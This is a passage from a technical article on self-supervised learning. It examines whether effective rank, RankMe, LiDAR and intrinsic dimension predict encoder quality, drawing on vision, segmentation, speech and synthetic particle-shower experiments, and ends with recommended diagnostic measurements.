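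Arputharaj and colleagues ran a larger test with 260 vision models, most of them trained with labels, and six image datasets. They correlated each gauge with the accuracy of a least-squares classifier. Intrinsic dimension, which they estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, was the only gauge with a significant correlation on all six datasets. Its correlations ranged from −0.76 on flower species to −0.18 on scenes, and RankMe's ranged from 0.09 to 0.46.

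Sorting the models by architecture changed the ranking of the gauges. Within the four families, RankMe had a significant positive correlation in 23 of 24 cases, whereas intrinsic dimension was unreliable for ResNets. On CIFAR-100, for instance, the correlations were:

| Gauge | ConvNeXt | RegNet | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| RankMe divided by the feature dimension | 0.27 (not significant) | −0.54 | −0.42 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
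| Intrinsic dimension | −0.81 | −0.56 | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.56 |

The second row suggests why RankMe did so well. Within a family, larger networks tend to be more accurate, and their feature vectors tend to have more dimensions, which raises RankMe. Dividing RankMe by the number of dimensions removes most of its correlation with accuracy and reverses it for RegNets. RankMe therefore seems to have tracked network size, which is known without computing a spectrum.

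The results for the 32 self-supervised models are more relevant to training by prediction. Among these models, RankMe correlated significantly with accuracy on only two of the six datasets, and intrinsic dimension did so on five. Stable rank, computed after subtracting the mean, correlated significantly on all six, with coefficients from 0.37 to 0.89. The group is small and mixes architectures, so the order of the measures could change, but the results show that the choice of rank measure can matter as much as the choice between rank and another quantity.

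### Image regions, speech and stronger regularisation

A linear probe on ImageNet gives one label to the whole image, while segmentation labels every region and so depends on the features of individual patches. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, followed 16 methods, including BYOL, SimSiam and I-JEPA, through training on four segmentation datasets. In all of them, segmentation quality fell late in training, even in runs whose loss and classification accuracy kept improving.

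Across checkpoints, the average Kendall's τ with segmentation quality was −0.08 for RankMe and −0.30 for LiDAR. Computing both on patch features raised the values to 0.24 and 0.33. Dai and colleagues' metric reached 0.57. It clusters the patch features, subtracts the average cluster radius from the distance between clusters, and adds a multiple of the effective rank. The cluster term measures whether different kinds of regions stay distinct, and the effective rank detects dimensional collapse.

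The two parts also separate different causes of the decline. In MoCo v3, a contrastive method, the patch features lost rank, while in DINO the clusters moved closer together relative to their size, which a measure of rank cannot detect. Even the combined measure worked poorly for DINO, with τ close to zero on three of the four datasets.

Checkpoints chosen with the combined gauge scored an average of 3.0 points higher on segmentation than the final checkpoints, on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap between predicted and true regions. MoCo v3 accounted for more than a third of the total gain, and the other 15 methods gained about 2.0 points on average. SimSiam gained less than one point on three of the four datasets, while BYOL gained between 5.7 and 7.8 points on all four. BYOL's best checkpoint for segmentation may therefore be well before the end of training, and its unlabelled rank curve shows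 little sign of this.

For speech, the evidence is more favourable to rank. Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, trained 30 models to predict codes for masked sections of audio, varying the batch size and the share of audio masked. They computed the effective rank of the features from all time steps together. The rank after 50,000 training steps correlated at about −0.90 with the word error rate after 200,000 steps, so a higher rank went with fewer errors. For the training loss, the correlation was about −0.30. The loss is misleading here because masking more audio makes prediction harder, which raises the loss, but can teach the model more.

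That result held for English speech from the same collection as the training data. The early rank had a correlation of only 0.16 with the final error rate on Basque speech and 0.32 with errors in verifying a speaker's identity. But the final models performed very similarly on both tasks, with word error rates on Basque differing by at most 2.8 points, so these weak correlations are only mild evidence against using early rank as a gauge.

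Regularisation can also push the rank past the point where it helps. Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained a small vision transformer on STL-10 and changed only the penalty against collapse. With SIGReg, the 256 projector outputs had an effective rank of 87.5 and linear-probe accuracy was 55.0%. With a penalty on unequal variances and correlations, the rank rose to 248.4 and accuracy fell to 51.1%. Another run, with a different alignment loss, had a rank of only 9.4 but still reached 49.2%. They conclude that "Effective rank is a collapse diagnostic, not a quality score." (They also list a run with a rank of 164.5 and an accuracy of 38.7%, but describe the same configuration as collapsed, so that rank is doubtful.)

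### A test with known answers

For photographs, nobody knows which facts a good encoder should retain at each checkpoint. Kakati instead generated images from three known numbers. Each image shows a simulated particle shower, the pattern of deposits that a high-energy particle leaves in a detector. The numbers are the particle's energy and two shape coordinates, which determine how the deposits are spread over four image channels. The two views in a training pair share these numbers and differ only in the random placement of the deposits.

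Kakati trained a small vision transformer encoder with 0.7 million parameters, using a reduced version of LeJEPA. This recipe pulls the projector outputs of the two views together, uses SIGReg to prevent collapse, and has no trained predictor. At each saved checkpoint, he froze the encoder and fitted linear readouts for the three numbers on 4,000 images. Readability is the share of each number's variance that the readouts explained on 2,000 other images, averaged over the three numbers.

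In nine of the ten default runs, readability rose at first, then fell sharply by 0.14 to 0.28 from its peak and never fully recovered. Meanwhile, the loss kept trending down and RankMe rose. All three encoded numbers became harder to read because the encoder lost one particular combination of them. In the 13 runs he examined most closely, two combinations remained almost perfectly readable while the third became less readable. Across all his experiments, 55 of 56 declines were along nearly the same combination.

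The decline is unlikely to come from the measurement, since it also appeared with two nonlinear readouts, with readouts for single patches and on a new set of test images. A masked autoencoder, which reconstructs hidden parts of the image, showed no decline in any of ten runs on the same images. The cause is less clear. No run showed the decline when the two views had only partly matching shape coordinates. In an untrained encoder and in one run shortly before its decline, the lost combination was among those on which the two views agreed least. Weight decay tends to remove such directions in the linear model of Tian and colleagues, but it cannot be the only cause, because one of three runs without it also declined.

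#### Signals that improved while the encoder got worse

Kakati then asked whether the decline could be detected from the usual label-free signals. He compared eleven of them, including the loss, the SIGReg penalty, LiDAR, RankMe and intrinsic dimension, between declining runs and runs with the same kinds of settings that did not decline. On eight of the eleven, the declining runs looked better at every checkpoint after the decline began. The loss and one other signal gave mixed results, and the declining runs looked consistently worse only on α-ReQ. The two groups contained different proportions of each shape distribution, so part of the difference between them could come from the settings.

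He also applied three standard methods for detecting a sudden change in a series. The best combinations of signal and method, which he picked after seeing the results, detected 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs of their start. Intrinsic dimension detected nine declines but also gave false alarms in six or seven of the 13 runs without a decline. RankMe detected at most six declines and LiDAR at most three.

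Using the signals to choose a checkpoint did not help either. In all 28 declining runs of this comparison, the checkpoints with the highest RankMe and the lowest loss came at or after the start of the decline. The same was true of the checkpoint with the highest LiDAR in all but one run. Readability at the chosen checkpoint was typically 0.21 lower than at the best one, the same gap as for the last checkpoint. In these runs, median readability was 0.97 at its peak and 0.77 at the end.

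A mistake in the first analysis shows how much LiDAR depends on its groups. Kakati had built groups whose images shared the energy but had newly drawn shapes. With those groups, two of the detection methods caught 23 to 25 of the 26 declines, with at most one false alarm. The groups differed mainly in energy, so one large eigenvalue reflected those differences. As the energy became harder to read, that eigenvalue fell, the spectrum became more even and LiDAR rose. A user who took LiDAR as a quality score would have mistaken the decline for progress. Building such groups also requires knowing the factors in advance, which is impossible for ordinary photographs.

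#### How far the test reaches

The experiments use one image generator, small encoders and only two views per image, whereas the recommended LeJEPA recipe uses ten. Raising the SIGReg weight to the recommended value reduced the share of runs with declines to three in ten, so the problem may be less common with better settings. The declines were also absent when the images were less grainy. The factors became harder to recover with the readouts used, but a more powerful readout might still recover them. Kakati set the alarm thresholds on runs with another shape distribution, and other detection methods might do better.

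These runs had no predictor, which is the most important limit on applying the test to methods like BYOL. SIGReg shaped the spectrum here, whereas the four accounts of the linear predictor concern training in which the predictor and the stop-gradient shape it. The test therefore cannot show how often BYOL loses information while its rank grows. It does show that the rank can rise and the loss can fall while the features lose useful content, and the definition of effective rank does not depend on how the features were produced.

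### Reading a rank curve

A low effective rank, computed after subtracting the mean, means that a few directions hold most of the variance. If similar models trained with the same method have a much higher rank, the low rank is good evidence of dimensional collapse and a reason to inspect the run. It does not prove that the other directions are empty or that accuracy is poor, as the run with a rank of 9.4 shows.

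A rising rank shows that energy is becoming more evenly spread across directions. This can happen because useful new directions are growing, but also because augmentation noise is growing, a dominant direction is shrinking, or the mean is losing its share. For the predictor, a rising stable rank means that more directions pass through at a strength comparable to the strongest. The rise in BYOL on ImageNet supports this claim about the predictor, but it doesn't show what the additional directions contain.

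A high rank shows that the features occupy most of the available directions with comparable energy. Random noise does that too. To say that a model makes good use of its whole feature space, one also needs to know that the directions carry information about the image and that this information helps with some task. Six measurements, taken at several checkpoints, would supply most of what is missing:

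1. Record the effective rank and stable rank together with the feature dimension, and compare models only if they share a method and an architecture.
2. Count the directions whose agreement ratio is above 0.5, say, on new images. Unlike LiDAR, this count does not fall when one direction becomes exceptionally stable.
3. Estimate the intrinsic dimension on a fixed set of images. If it falls while the rank rises, the surface that contains the features is probably bending through more directions, and the rank overstates how many independent quantities the model represents.
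4. Train a linear probe on the strongest direction, then on the strongest two, four, eight and so on, after giving every direction the same variance. The point where accuracy stops rising indicates how many directions that task uses. Repeat this for several tasks, because ten object classes may need far fewer directions than thousands of species.
5. Keep a small labelled set, or a set of artificial images with known factors, and track each factor separately. An average over many factors can hide the loss of one.
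6. For tasks that depend on image regions, repeat the measurements on patch features and measure how well clusters of patches stay apart.
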